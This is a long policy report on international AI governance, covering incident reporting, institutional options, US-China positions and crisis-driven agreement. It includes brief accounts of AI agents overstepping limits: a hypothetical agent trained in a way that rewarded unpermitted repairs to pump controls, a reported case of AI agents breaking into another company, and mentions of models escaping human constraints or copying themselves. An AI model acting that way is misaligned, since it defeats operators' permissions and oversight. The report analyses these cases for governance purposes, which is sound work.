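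On Wednesday, a factory and a hospital in two other countries find the same problem in the same version. Officials treat the three near misses as one case and escalate it. Norvia orders the developer to suspend that version.

Ostria leads the investigation because the first report came from there. Norvia secures the developer's records. Norvia and the other two countries each send a representative. The developer's engineers explain how the agent works but don't write the conclusions. After 30 days, the investigators publish the basic facts.

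In their final report, nine months later, the investigators find that a training update had rewarded the agent for finishing repairs even when it lacked permission. They recommend a test for this behaviour, and the governments have 90 days to say whether they will require it. Rival developers can run the test on their own agents. Norvia's regulator may still fine the developer, but must gather its own evidence rather than use what engineers told the investigators in confidence.

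Reporting could fail at several points. The engineer might not check the pump controls, the water company might stay quiet to avoid bad publicity, or Norvia might protect its developer. A contact point and a deadline would make delay more obvious, but they can't force a government to be honest.

### Secrets and security leaks

An incident report can contain trade secrets, personal data and instructions for repeating an attack. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned that reports could leak and that attackers could target the reporting system itself. Sharing reports more widely makes a leak more likely. If each of the 23 participants in the October meeting had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak would be 37 per cent.

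After an incident, all members could receive the warning signs and precautions, while only the investigating countries would see the logs. A public report could follow once developers had fixed the weakness, as often happens with software flaws. Governments would probably still withhold military incidents, so the system would give an incomplete picture of the most sensitive uses of AI.

Too much secrecy also defeats the purpose of reporting. If a regulator keeps a report to itself, other developers can repeat the mistake, as TWA did. A rule could require a short public lesson from every serious investigation, even if the evidence stayed secret.

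### Fear of lawsuits

A company may worry that victims or prosecutors will use its report against it. The European Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may reassure a company, but it doesn't prevent a lawsuit over the same facts.

Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $5 million in legal fees, investigation and lost business. If the company hides the incident and is found out, it pays the same $5 million plus a fine. Under California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, hiding the incident is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 83 per cent. The EU's maximum fine is much larger and, as Latham & Watkins explain, also applies to failures to report. If the company faced a fine of $300 million, reporting would be cheaper on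 average once the chance of discovery reached about 1.6 per cent. These figures assume the maximum fine, which regulators might not impose.

A safe harbour would encourage companies to report incidents by reducing the penalties they risk when they do. It should be narrow. Regulators could waive fines for unintentional breaches that companies report promptly, as the FAA does for pilots. But victims should keep their right to compensation, and deliberate concealment should stay punishable.

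### Too many reports

If regulators asked for every near miss, they could overlook the important ones. Suppose AI agents carry out a billion tasks a day and try to exceed their permissions in one task in a million. Regulators would receive 1,000 reports a day, most of them about attempts that existing safeguards had blocked.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that people confuse incident reporting with information-sharing and incident response, which can produce rules that are too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight. Its members would benefit from having fewer duties, but the distinction is useful. Developers could report routine blocked attempts as monthly totals, report new or serious near misses individually, and use the emergency contact point only when another country might need to act.

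### What a rising count means

A better reporting system will probably make AI look more dangerous at first. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents in one year and people report 10 per cent of them. The next year there are 800, but people report 30 per cent. The official count rises from 100 to 240 even though there were fewer incidents.

Governments should not rank countries or companies by their number of reports, because that would reward those that hid the most incidents. Since the use of AI is growing, the number of incidents per million tasks would be a fairer measure than the total, but it would still depend on how many people report. Deaths and long shutdowns of essential services are harder to hide than near misses, so changes in their frequency would be better evidence of whether AI is getting safer.

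## Would this take one organisation or several?

An international AI regime would need someone to maintain shared definitions, set minimum standards and pass on incident reports. One agency could do all of this, or governments could divide the work among several bodies, many of which already exist. Dividing it looks more realistic, although urgent warnings would work much better from a single office, which does not exist as of late 2026.

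### Four organisations or seven

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) groups the possible tasks into four organisations. It leaves open whether these would be new bodies or extensions of existing ones.

| Proposed organisation | What it would do | Existing examples | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about AI's opportunities and risks | The UN's climate panel | Little research on advanced AI, political interference |
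| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly check that they do | ICAO, the IAEA, the FATF | Persuading countries to join, keeping up with AI |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Misuse of the systems it spreads, lack of infrastructure and training |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the computing power and models to work on safety | CERN, the particle physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models, drawing safety researchers away from those companies |

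International leaders have most often called for some version of the governance organisation, according to Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*.

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos, covers 49 proposals and sorts them into seven types by what the institution would do:

1. Build scientific consensus.
2. Build political consensus and set norms.
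3. Coordinate policy and regulation.
4. Enforce standards or restrictions.
5. Stabilise a crisis and respond to emergencies.
6. Carry out joint research.
7. Distribute AI's benefits or access to it.

The longer list separates discussing rules, coordinating them and enforcing them, which Ho and colleagues mostly combine in their governance organisation. The separation is useful because a government might join a discussion forum but refuse to admit inspectors. The list also includes emergency response, which is not among the eight functions Ho and colleagues considered. Bremmer and Suleyman's proposed stability board would be an emergency-response institution.

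### The case for one agency

A single agency could settle contradictions between rules. If one body defined a dangerous capability and another designed the test for it, they might disagree about what to measure, and neither could overrule the other. With a single agency, regulators would also know where to send urgent reports.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea of a single agency but contains some of the best arguments for one. It warns that when nobody is in charge, several institutions may duplicate one another's work and still leave gaps, which makes it harder to hold governments to account. Dissatisfied countries can also take an issue to whichever body suits them best ("forum shopping") or set up a rival body.

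An agency with several jobs could also offer countries help in exchange for accepting rules. The IAEA helps members with civilian nuclear technology and also inspects them. Ho and colleagues suggest that access to advanced AI might similarly persuade countries to accept safety rules. If separate bodies handled access and safety, a country could accept the help and ignore the rules, unless the two bodies agreed to make access conditional on following them.

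### The case for several

The Carnegie Endowment expects a regime complex, meaning several overlapping institutions with no single body in charge. It gives three reasons:

- AI raises different problems, such as military use and poor countries' access, and specialised institutions can work on them at the same time.
- Each problem needs different members. Some need every country, some need a few with the right expertise, and some need companies at the table.
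- Governments can start with non-binding agreements, without waiting for a treaty.

The last of these matters because a single large treaty gives opponents more to block. Suppose governments have five disputes to settle and a 70 per cent chance of settling each one. If one treaty has to settle all five, it has a 17 per cent chance of success. With five separate agreements, they could expect three or four to succeed. This assumes the disputes are independent, but in a real negotiation a country might give way on one point in return for another, and a single treaty makes such trades easier.

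Climate change already has a regime complex, with separate treaties, a scientific panel and several funds. The Carnegie Endowment treats cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers has left its governance extremely fragmented. Relations between the United States and China suggest that AI governance could easily fragment in the same way.

Nabil makes a related case against a broad UN agency. He argues that autonomous weapons, facial recognition and economic development call for different expertise, and that UN members disagree even about narrow questions. In October 2023, five countries, including India and Russia, voted against a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons, and eight, including China, abstained. Nabil would rather existing UN bodies dealt with AI in their own fields. He objects to an agency without a specific mandate, so his argument is much weaker against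 the limited agency that Chesterman and Hall propose.

However, existing UN bodies have trouble coordinating. A survey presented in Geneva in July found 623 UN projects to build countries' AI skills and institutions, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Only 87 involved more than one UN body. A training course doesn't always need two agencies, but 14 per cent is low for a system with 66 bodies working on the same subject.

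The Geneva Centre for Security Policy commentary *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* argues that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime, but start with narrow, practical measures from which institutions grow. Aviation only partly fits this account. The Chicago Convention created ICAO all at once, but an air navigation treaty had existed since 1919.

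### Sending one warning

Suppose Ostria, the imaginary country whose water company found an AI agent in its pump controls, wants to warn every other government that evening. With a single agency, it makes one call and the agency alerts everyone else. If all 193 UN members belonged, the agency would need 193 contacts, whereas without an agency the same countries would need 18,528 links, one for each pair.

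With several bodies, the warning may have to pass from one to another. Ostria might tell a group of Western countries, which would then tell a group led by China. If each step works nine times in ten, a country in the Western group has a 90 per cent chance of getting the warning, and a country in the China-led group has an 81 per cent chance. Overlapping membership can help. If Ostria told both groups directly, a country in both would have a 99 per cent chance of hearing from at least one.

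A single agency could also fail because Norvia, whose company built the AI agent, might persuade it to wait for more evidence, leaving everyone else without a warning. The nuclear notification convention avoids this by letting a country warn others directly or through the IAEA, and an AI agreement could do the same.

The office that receives warnings would need very little authority. It would have to forward them without waiting for a vote, but it wouldn't need to inspect companies or decide which models are dangerous. The need for fast warnings is a good reason to have one place to report, but not to give that office every other job. A smaller group of countries with skilled testers could develop the tests.

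### Who can do what now

The table shows the main bodies as of early December 2026.

| Body | What it can do | Definitions | Minimum standards | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess evidence, without recommending policy | Can inform them | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Bring governments and others together to talk | Discussion only | Discussion only | Discussion only |
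| OECD | Agree on non-binding principles, publish companies' reports | AI system, incident and hazard | Non-binding principles | Shared categories, but no alert service |
| Network of national AI institutes | Compare methods and run joint tests | Testing methods | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Bind the countries that ratify it | Follows the OECD | Human rights duties | No |
| Technical standards bodies | Publish voluntary standards | Technical terms | Engineering and management | No alert service |
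| World AI Cooperation Organization | Still being set up | None yet | Plans to harmonise technical standards | Not among its announced main functions |

The UN panel is the closest existing body to the scientific commission that Ho and colleagues describe. It has 40 members and a three-year remit, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Such a body may struggle to agree at this stage. Maas and Villalobos cite the objection that the climate panel followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments, while AI has had nothing comparable.

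Nine countries and the EU launched the network of national AI institutes in November 2024. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 they renamed it to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. The network has no power to approve a model or stop its release.

The Council of Europe convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three of the Council's own members, have ratified it. The parties to the convention will meet in a conference that can make recommendations. Each country can apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or deal with those companies through other measures, so AI developers may not have the same duties everywhere.

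Technical standards can gain legal force when a law refers to them. The joint committee of Europe's standards bodies approved its first standard to support the EU's AI Act this summer, according to Brookings. Global bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also publish AI standards. But ISO, unlike ICAO in aviation, doesn't check whether countries enforce its standards.

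### China's new organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, but the organisation is independent of the UN. By 9 November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

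The organisation's main functions will include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI, according to RCC, a communications organisation of former Soviet states. China's foreign ministry emphasises practical help for developing countries. The organisation therefore looks more like Ho and colleagues' body for spreading access to AI than an inspectorate.

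At a Brookings meeting in July, participants noted that no Western country had signed and described the organisation as "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The meeting was only a week after the signing, so it is too early to judge what the organisation will do. Some participants worried that the organisation and Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, would deepen the division of AI governance into two camps.

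The camps overlap a little. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Shanghai agreement in July. A country in both could pass information between them, or follow whichever side's standards were easier to meet.

### What the Geneva dialogue produced

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

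The main written result was the co-chairs' summary, which came out in September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI could do a lot for development, but countries need the capacity to use it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so poorer countries need investment and help.
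- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to make existing initiatives more coherent.

None of these is a commitment to a particular rule. There may also be less agreement on human rights than there seems to be. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by three legal scholars for EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, examines the national statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be grounded in human rights law. The joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights, and neither did Japan's. The scholars thought universal access to AI was the only common theme that could lead to commitments.

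Consultations for the dialogue had shown a similar split. According to Brookings, governments ranked capacity building first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups asked the co-chairs to include red lines, such as bans on mass biometric surveillance and on AI that worsens chemical or nuclear threats. The four areas of convergence do not include red lines.

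Costa Rica made the most practical proposal for shared rules. According to a United Nations transcript, it asked countries to work on shared terminology, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reporting before the next dialogue, in New York in May 2027. This work would also prepare for mutual recognition of tests and certificates. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, had led the discussions on safe AI with Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI.

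In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), the two women later called Geneva an important first step. They pointed out that the scientists who assess AI's risks still had no formal channel to the diplomats. They also asked the UN to build a common safety baseline from existing codes, and to pay for poorer countries and researchers to take part.

In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) suggested using the first two dialogues to produce a paper on how the institutions could fit together. Time for this may be short, because the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more dialogue.

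### The function without a home

The OECD partly covers definitions. Its definition of an AI system is widely accepted, but no body that includes both the United States and China maintains a common compute threshold or test for dangerous capabilities. Several organisations partly cover minimum standards, but none can audit whether countries meet a common minimum level of safety.

Incident reporting has the biggest gap. The OECD's shared categories are a start, but no international body has a duty to receive an urgent AI report from one government and warn the rest. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, described shared reporting as the most important safety infrastructure to build. Shared reporting could eventually grow into an international incident response centre.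 Which institutions should handle serious incidents was one of two topics for closed-door talks at a meeting in Athens (The Future Society, 2026). Singapore's reporting pilot and the monitoring body that Finland and Norway want are still proposals.

An OECD centre would have the technical groundwork but would leave out China unless it admitted non-members. An office in Shanghai would have the opposite problem. A small UN office could reach almost every government, and it could use the OECD's categories instead of writing its own. One speaker at the Brookings meeting described the UN's most plausible role as "conductor of an orchestra", coordinating existing institutions. The Global Dialogue could recommend such an office in May, but governments would still have to create it, pay for it and agree to answer its calls.

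## Would the United States, China and other countries agree?

By the end of November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about AI incidents and to keep people involved in major military decisions. Neither had accepted an international rule that would slow its own developers or let foreign inspectors examine their work. The EU already has binding rules at home, and many poorer countries want access to AI at least as much as protection from it. Agreement now looks possible on warnings and definitions but not on limits.

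### The American position

In early November President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). He sounded less flexible on 19 November, when he told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". He then opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), and vowed to block "globalist regulation", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting*.

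Trump did not name a bill or rule that he wanted to stop, as IANS noted, so his speech leaves open whether he objects only to globalist regulation or to robust regulation of any kind. In the first case, he could still support strict American rules and then compare them with other countries' rules, but in the second he would have little to offer in treaty negotiations.

In an open letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. A government could help develop these tools without committing to use them, so this request is easier to grant than a request for a pause. The letter is good evidence of worry inside the companies, but it does not commit their managers to anything.

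### The Chinese position

On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). China has so far regulated AI through separate measures, such as its rules on generative services.

The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay says frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay makes it harder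 to argue that Chinese leaders have never considered the danger, though it is not a policy.

President Xi Jinping called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He also called AI an engine of growth and urged APEC members to use it to upgrade their industries. Xi's government evidently wants to manage AI's risks while spreading the technology, which is compatible with common safety standards but much less so with foreign inspectors. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

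### Europe and the countries that want access

The EU has gone furthest towards binding rules, and at the UN dialogue in Geneva it asked for AI to be grounded in human rights law. But Chatham House says the EU is retreating from safety towards "competitiveness" because of industry pressure, the need for growth and fear of an American backlash. Chatham House also says the "Brussels effect", in which other countries copy European rules, has yet to appear in AI. The delay to the AI Act's high-risk requirements supports this account. However, since Chatham House wrote this in March, the Commission has gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic.

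Britain promised AI regulation and then focused on attracting American investment. Other middle powers are also counting on AI for growth, and worry that they will lose access to the best models. Singapore is a partial exception because it wants not only a share of the industry but also an incident-reporting pilot.

Most developing countries have no frontier developer and depend on technology from the United States or China. Before the Geneva dialogue, governments ranked building countries' AI capacity above safety. A strict regime would therefore probably have to offer developing countries something in return, such as computing power or help with open models. Their support would make the regime more legitimate, but most of them have no frontier training to restrain.

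### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that the two militaries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Wu reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

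The two governments use different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcement, which refers to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese announcement, which refers to "AI incidents". Neither quoted sentence explains what an incident is. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese firm but damaged nothing, officials in Washington might see no reason to call, while officials in Beijing might see a hostile act that the Americans had concealed. The channel would be more useful with a shared list of events that always require a call.

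On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

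The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", a much smaller category. A drone that chose its own target might break the first version but comply with the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

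The understanding would also be very hard to verify. An inspector could count warheads, but could not easily tell whether an officer had considered a computer's recommendation or approved it within a second. It may still hold because each leader has his own reasons to keep control of his forces. For the same reason, it shows little about whether they would accept a limit that either wanted to break.

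Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

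### Why agreement might need a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Chatham House argues that binding coordination on many aspects of AI is now close to impossible. The United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and both it and China hope for an advantage that no rival could match. International institutions lack enforcement powers and technical staff. Countries increasingly disagree about basic facts, including which evidence of danger to believe.

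The authorities also have far less money than the companies. Chatham House cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million for two years. Regulators with so little money often have to rely on what developers tell them.

A crisis could change this by making inaction more damaging than cooperation. Leaders would have public attention and a reason to override the officials and companies that normally block new rules. The opportunity would be short, because public attention would fade and interest groups would regain their influence. Chatham House thinks governments should prepare to use a crisis well, though it does not want one.

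The argument understates one American interest. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, but not Chinese ones. If Bessent is right about Chinese models and cyberattacks, the United States has a reason to want rules that bind both countries.

### Three crises and what followed

Chatham House describes the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 as interventionist, the response to the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 as networked, and the response to the COVID-19 pandemic as improvised.

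The financial crisis produced the quickest reform of international rules. Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. By April 2009 the G20 had turned the Financial Stability Forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board, and in December 2010 the Basel Committee published its new capital standards, Basel III. The committees, the experts and the method of setting standards already existed. But even after such a severe crisis, governments did not sign a binding treaty on bank capital.

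WannaCry encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017 and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Microsoft had issued a fix for the underlying flaw two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A security researcher slowed the attack within hours by registering a web address he found in its code. Chatham House credits the episode with strengthening national cyber authorities and clarifying what states should not do in cyberspace. Those norms had little immediate effect, as six weeks later another attack, NotPetya, exploited the same flaw and did more financial damage.

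Governments cooperated poorly during COVID-19. After the World Health Organization declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, they closed borders and competed for supplies. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the emergency began, but postponed the details of how to share pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. COVID-19 was much deadlier than the other two crises, so the amount of harm does not determine how well governments cooperate.

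Chatham House points to four other factors: whether leaders present the event as a shared crisis, whether someone has accepted authority to act, whether channels for cooperation already exist, and whether the main players' incentives align. An AI disaster might meet none of these conditions. If a Chinese model helped criminals shut down American hospitals, many Americans would see that as a reason to race faster.

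### What to prepare

Most of the recommendations in Chatham House's paper involve doing slow work in advance:

- Diplomats would draft treaty texts in separate modules, including red lines, that governments could adopt quickly.
- National AI institutes would get money and a formal role in emergencies, with conditions set beforehand for when their powers apply.
- Engineers would build ways to shut down models, interrupt dangerous activity and distribute fixes.
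- Officials and experts would plan how to explain a crisis without causing panic or blaming the wrong party.
- Rival governments would set up back-channels like the Cold War hotlines, and their experts would build contacts of their own.
- Companies would share more information with governments through channels that both sides trust.

The incident channel between the United States and China is an early version of the fifth measure. Treaty modules would be easy to write, but they might not fit the disaster that happens. For example, a module about stolen model weights would not help much if banks' AI systems all failed together. Emergency powers are easier to create than to end, which is presumably why Chatham House wants them to be subject to democratic accountability.

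### Agreements without a disaster

These three cases cannot show that a crisis is necessary for agreement, because each was chosen for having one. The Chicago Convention of 1944 did not follow a particular air disaster. Governments expected civil aviation to boom after the war, and airlines could not cross foreign territory without permission. Agreement gave each country something it wanted and could not get alone. The convention is an imperfect counterexample, though, because the Second World War was itself a crisis.

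The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a stronger example. Governments had signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. The scientists had measured an alarming change, but no catastrophe had happened. Manufacturers could also see a market for substitutes. There is no equally convincing measurement of the danger from AI, and nobody has a safe substitute for a frontier model.

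These cases fit Chatham House's more careful statement that governance regimes "have rarely emerged from foresight alone". They suggest that a large shared benefit, or evidence that rivals both accept, can sometimes lead countries to agree without a disaster.

### What governments did after the incidents of 2026

Responses to the incidents of 2026 give limited evidence of whether countries would agree. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, European regulators used powers they already had, and California sued. Singapore proposed its reporting pilot in October. The United States and China announced their channel about two months after the break-in, following weeks of public calls for stricter regulation. Nothing in the announcement shows that the break-in led to the channel.

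As Chatham House would have predicted, none of this created a binding international rule. But governments did agree on something useful without waiting for deaths. Minor incidents seem to be enough to get governments to agree to talk and give warning, which requires little of them. Nobody can yet tell how serious an incident would have to be before governments accepted limits. This makes the crisis argument hard to disprove, because if no treaty follows the next incident, the argument's supporters can reply that the incident was too small.

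### The case against negotiating

Lewis sets three conditions for an AI agreement. The parties must see the same danger, agree that they need to deal with it, and keep the number of participants small. The Cuban Missile Crisis gave American and Soviet leaders, who also remembered the Second World War, a shared fear of nuclear war. Lewis sees no equivalent for AI. He also thinks the UN has too many members to start the talks. He would not let companies take part as equals, because the negotiations could turn into "seminars".

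His second condition looks a little closer to being met than it did when he wrote on 31 August. China then appeared unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, but less than a month later it agreed to a dialogue. The *Qiushi* essay also suggests that some influential people in China fear losing control of AI. Still, Lewis thought China believed it could manage the risks without pausing development, and Bessent's remarks suggest that the US government believes it can too.

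Lewis also warns that China might negotiate to hold back the United States. He writes that in talks on conventional weapons, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. AI would offer similar opportunities. Suppose the United States has 75 units of computing power and China has 15, roughly the proportions in the estimates that Gomes cites. An equal cap of 30 units would cut American capacity by 60 per cent and let China double its own. A freeze would preserve a five-to-one American lead, which China would have good reason to reject. There may be no neutral limit, in which case the two countries would have to bargain over the ratio, as naval powers did in 1922. Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than Britain and the United States, came to resent it, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

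Fear of cheating also makes agreement harder. If one side stopped a training run and the other continued in secret, the side that stopped might permanently lose its lead. Chip counts and other checks would reduce this danger but not remove it. The fear matters much less for incident reporting, because a government that fails to report an incident gains only a little secrecy, while one that secretly breaks a training limit might gain a decisive advantage. Mistrust is therefore a good reason to start with incident reports rather than refuse all cooperation.

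Other critics suspect AI companies of seeking rules that favour themselves. In November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a law requiring outside testing and possibly a delay before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since safety rules burden small firms most, but large companies also lobby against rules. Chatham House cites a report that the digital industry's lobbying budget in Brussels rose by more than half in four years. Rules that apply only to the largest training runs would mostly spare start-ups.

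Stauffacher warned that other governments may see a limit on frontier training as a way for the United States and China to protect their lead.

### Why some want to act early

The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes an initiative whose organisers want governments, companies and security experts to shape AI together before today's choices become "tomorrow's constraints". David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this dilemma in 1980. People can easily change a new technology, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become expensive.

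Arms control provides a good example of the harm that delay can do. By 1970 the United States had begun to deploy missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in this technology, and the arms agreement they signed in 1972 did not ban it. The Soviet Union deployed its own version within a few years, and both sides then faced many more warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had led much of the American diplomacy, later said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences. American officials who now see their lead in AI as a reason to avoid limits are in a similar position, although a lead in AI could last longer or be more useful.

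Early action has also worked. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there. Agreement was easier because neither superpower had built such a weapon or badly wanted one. The closest equivalent in AI would be a ban on something that companies do not yet sell and armies do not yet rely on, such as systems designed to copy themselves beyond their owners' control.

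Acting early risks locking in the wrong rule. But in the near term, people who want to act early and people who expect a crisis would do much of the same work. Both need draft texts, trained evaluators and working contacts between rivals.

### Starting without one of the two powers

A coalition could start without the United States or China, but how much it could achieve would depend on which of them stayed out. The shares below are based on the same estimates of computing power. They are upper limits because they assume that every other country joins.

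| Coalition | Share of AI computing power | What it could do | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both powers and others | 100% | Set limits on frontier training | Speed, since either could hold up a deal |
| United States and others, without China | 85% | Agree on tests, attach safety conditions to chip sales | Any say over Chinese developers and the models they release |
| China and others, without the United States | 25% | Share standards, spread access to AI | Most of the leading developers |
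| Neither power | 10% | Share definitions and incident reports, set rules for buyers | Control over almost all frontier training |

Countries other than the United States and China have more influence than their computing power alone would give them. The Netherlands makes the essential chip-printing machines, and Europe, Japan and India have customers that AI companies want. European law already binds American developers that sell in Europe. But these countries rely on American models, and many rely on American military protection, so they would hesitate to cut off supplies to force the United States into a treaty.

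Lewis thinks any agreement without China would have limited value. He is probably right about limits on capability. Chinese developers make many of the strongest open models, which Epoch AI estimates are only about three months behind the best closed ones. A coalition that made its developers delay each release by three months could lose its whole lead. Other duties would not put its members at this disadvantage. Protecting model weights from theft, for example, makes AI safer and also helps a country in a race.

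Some of the members could come from the American-led Pax Silica partnership. Chatham House notes that it rests on shared interests in supply chains rather than shared democratic values, and that some scholars think such a coalition could be stronger. The partnership could add safety conditions to its chip arrangements, but not while the US government opposes them. China would probably see those conditions as another export control, and would have more reason to build up its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

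A coalition could reduce that risk by letting any country join on the same terms and by using incident categories that the channel between the United States and China could also adopt. The nuclear regime grew in a similar way. China and France did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature, but the treaty still led many countries to accept inspections in the meantime. However, China had no treaty obligation during those years to withhold nuclear weapons technology from other countries, and American officials concluded that it had helped Pakistan's weapons programme.
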